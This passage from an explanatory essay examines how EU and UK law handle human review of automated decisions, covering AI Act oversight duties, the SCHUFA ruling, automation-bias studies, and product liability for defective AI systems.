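The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the check where a mistake does the most harm.

### The deployer's duty, and when it starts

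The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using a high-risk system, its "deployer", to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help investigators if the logs record how long reviewers spent on each case.

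Neither article sets a minimum review time or a maximum workload. A bank could give a trained, fully authorised officer 400 cases a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. A court could hold that the "necessary support" includes enough time, but no court has had to decide this, because the duties don't apply yet.

Most of these requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand.

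| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

According to the regulation, the duties were delayed because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Other systems already on the market when the duties start must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore spend years using a hiring tool that went on the market in November 2027 without Article 14 applying to the tool.

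In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but for a reviewer with 72 seconds per case, its requirements are not detailed enough. The delay could still be useful if the standards explain how a provider should test whether people can oversee its system.

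### When the decision window is one second

If AI software disconnects part of an electricity network within a second of detecting a dangerous fault, no engineer can override that decision before it takes effect. Article 14 requires effective oversight during use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every output.

The provider could therefore let engineers set limits in advance, such as the largest number of homes the software may disconnect. It could alert them when disconnections become unusually frequent, and let them switch to a simpler protection system and restore power within minutes. Restoring power would reverse the software's output, an option Article 14 lists.

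A stop button protects people from later mistakes more than from the first one. If the software wrongly cuts power to another district every minute and an engineer needs five minutes to recognise the pattern, about five lose it before anyone intervenes.

The difficult cases are fast actions that nobody can reverse, such as a medical device giving a harmful electric shock. Under a strict reading, such a device might breach Article 14 because nobody can override it in time. That reading would rule out many useful safety systems, so courts will probably accept limits and testing before use instead. The testing must then be good enough to make up for the missing human check. Cars fall largely under separate vehicle rules, so Article 14 doesn't directly settle the case of emergency braking.

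### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is one example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

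Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, adding a clerk who approves everything doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The review should be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the SCHUFA case (*Case C‑634/21*, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a different way to avoid the rule, in which one company calculates a score and another formally decides. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. According to the judgment, SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

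The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender made an automated decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it had calculated the score and the lender didn't know.

The CJEU closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly. Law firm Noerr's article *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* reports the ruling that creating a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

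The test in the judgment is what determines the outcome, regardless of who signs the letter. If a bank employee opens every application but refuses everyone below a certain score, the score can still count as the decision. It is less clear how much reliance is enough. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the danger to victims of domestic violence, in which police followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time. That rate may reflect strong reliance, but officers judging independently would also often agree with an accurate system. The share of wrong recommendations that officers reject would be more revealing.

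### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed its version. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

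The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The difference is clearest for a clerk who has the power to reject a decision but approves it after two seconds without opening the file:

| Rule | When a decision counts as automated | The clerk's decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | It rests solely on automated processing | Probably automated |
| UK, general rule | No person is meaningfully involved | Probably automated |
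| UK, intelligence services | No person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it | Not automated |

The EU prohibits automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. Britain now generally allows them with safeguards, and keeps tighter restrictions mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation making such a decision in Britain must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

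The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about which cases qualify. They could use this power to accept or exclude reviews that last two seconds.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't provide the protection that even a well-written policy depends on. The policies then create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error, as in the moral crumple zone.

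Part of the evidence comes from experiments that Green ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. Participants used an algorithm's risk scores to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. They made worse predictions than the algorithm alone and couldn't judge its accuracy. The scores also influenced their predictions unequally, raising estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowering them for white defendants.

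Green also discusses *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the company that developed it kept the method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges could disagree with the score, and it required written warnings about the score's limits. Green sees the case as an example of how the promise of oversight can make a questionable tool acceptable without improving it.

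The legal example is better evidence for the claim about legitimacy than the experiments are for a general claim that human reviewers are incompetent. The participants in the experiments were members of the public recruited online, who know less about defendants than a judge does. But professional experience doesn't reliably prevent poor review, as the radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions showed.

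Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence. This process would expose a plan that gives reviewers only a few seconds per decision. It could also delay useful systems, so the agency should compare the algorithm with its present staff, who also make mistakes.

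### The EU supervisor's advice

The EDPS paper of 2025 supports much of this diagnosis. It warns against assuming that a system will recognise an unusual case and hand it to a person, because the system may not detect that the case is beyond its ability or may have no way to pass it on. A welfare office that reviews only the cases its software flags as difficult could miss errors in decisions to which the software assigns high confidence.

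Explanations do not always help either, and one that is easy to read can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation.

The EDPS also holds that a decision can count as automated even if a person makes the final choice. It advises organisations to treat a recommendation system as automated if staff rely on it heavily. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, but the paper offers practical advice, not a legal interpretation.

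The EDPS advises organisations to match review time to the judgement they are asking for, and to hand over control early enough for the person to think and respond. It suggests that auditors check whether reviewers have enough time and information. If a decision isn't urgent, reviewers can record their own view before they see the machine's output. This makes it possible to measure how often the output changes their minds and whether those changes are improvements.

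The EDPS doesn't recommend a minimum review time, which is sensible because the tasks vary so much, but this leaves each organisation to prove that the time it allows is enough. An organisation can gather some of that evidence by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them. Airports, for example, use software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then tells screeners whether they spotted them.

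### Experiments with reviewers

Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without time pressure and with and without AI advice, some of which was wrong.

The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but the researchers also measured a 7% rate of automation bias, counting cases in which an expert abandoned a correct initial estimate after wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make such cases more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe, because hurried experts moved further towards the wrong answer.

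This is evidence against the view that less time always means more missed errors. But the experiment had only 28 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency. It also tested careful specialists in a study, not employees near the end of a long shift.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) studied a task closer to office work. Four groups of three people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises, each with 41 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The study didn't measure how many errors participants caught, so we don't know whether their preferred methods worked better.

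Giving reviewers more time would not fix every problem. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some from an AI that was not, and some received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These results don't depend on a tight time limit, so a rule guaranteeing five minutes per case might leave this bias in place.

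### What review offers besides accuracy

Human review has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles for the person, including protecting the dignity of those affected and answering for the result. A person who loses a benefit may reasonably want another person to listen and give reasons, even if the decision stays the same.

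Review can also bring in facts that the system lacks. A benefits algorithm might have a record only that a claimant missed three appointments, while the claimant can explain that she was in hospital. Her explanation isn't in the original file, so the reviewer's advantage comes from talking to her, not from being better at prediction.

These benefits favour appeals over a quick check of every case. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions and has 150 hours for review. It could spend 54 seconds on every decision or, if 300 people contest theirs, half an hour on each appeal. Hearing appeals might barely change average accuracy across the 10,000, but reviewers would have time to consider people's objections properly.

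An appeal helps only those who use it, so the office must make appeals easy and, as with insurance denials, check a random sample of uncontested decisions. It must also let the reviewer change the result, because a polite conversation with someone who can't change it does little for the affected person's dignity.

Green's criticism is still strong against governments that use a hurried reviewer to justify an unreliable system, but it is weaker against a right of appeal, which can be valuable even when the system is good.

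### Product liability without a careless reviewer

An injured person may find it hard to prove that a reviewer was careless, especially if the reviewer had only seconds. EU product liability law doesn't require that proof, because it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not anyone was negligent. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly includes software and AI systems, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers those placed on the market earlier.

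Suppose a hospital's AI-controlled infusion pump proposes ten times the correct dose. A nurse confirms the dose within three seconds, and the patient is injured. The patient must prove that the pump was defective, that the injury occurred and that the defect caused it. The patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer or the nurse was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

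Proving a defect in complex software can still be difficult. If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The directive also tells courts to presume certain facts:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence as ordered | The pump was defective |
| The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The pump was defective |
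| The pump obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The pump was defective |
| The pump was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices in August 2028, a pump that staff can't effectively oversee may also break a mandatory safety rule. Poor oversight design would then be useful evidence for the patient rather than a reason to blame the nurse.

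Under the EU rule, a manufacturer found liable for a defect owes the victims full compensation. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce it. The nurse's mistake therefore doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the driver's share of the fault reduced Tesla's compensatory damages.

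Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise from software updates under their control, and courts can consider that a system keeps learning after its sale. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes that defence.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used only for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. The directive wouldn't have helped Citibank recover a mistaken payment or PocketOS recover the cost of its deleted database, and it wouldn't compensate OQ for a refused loan.

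### The abandoned AI liability directive

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of those other claims. It covered cases in which someone, such as the organisation using the system, was at fault. If a deployer had ignored the instructions for monitoring a high-risk system, for example, a court could have presumed under certain conditions that this failure led to the harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about such systems.

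The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each EU country's national law. A job applicant rejected because a recruiter accepted a faulty AI ranking can't use the product liability directive, since it doesn't cover missing out on a job.

The applicant may have a claim for discrimination under national law, or for compensation under the GDPR if the employer breached it. A GDPR claim requires proof of the breach, the damage and the causal link between them, but not proof that a particular recruiter was careless. The employer can avoid paying only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.
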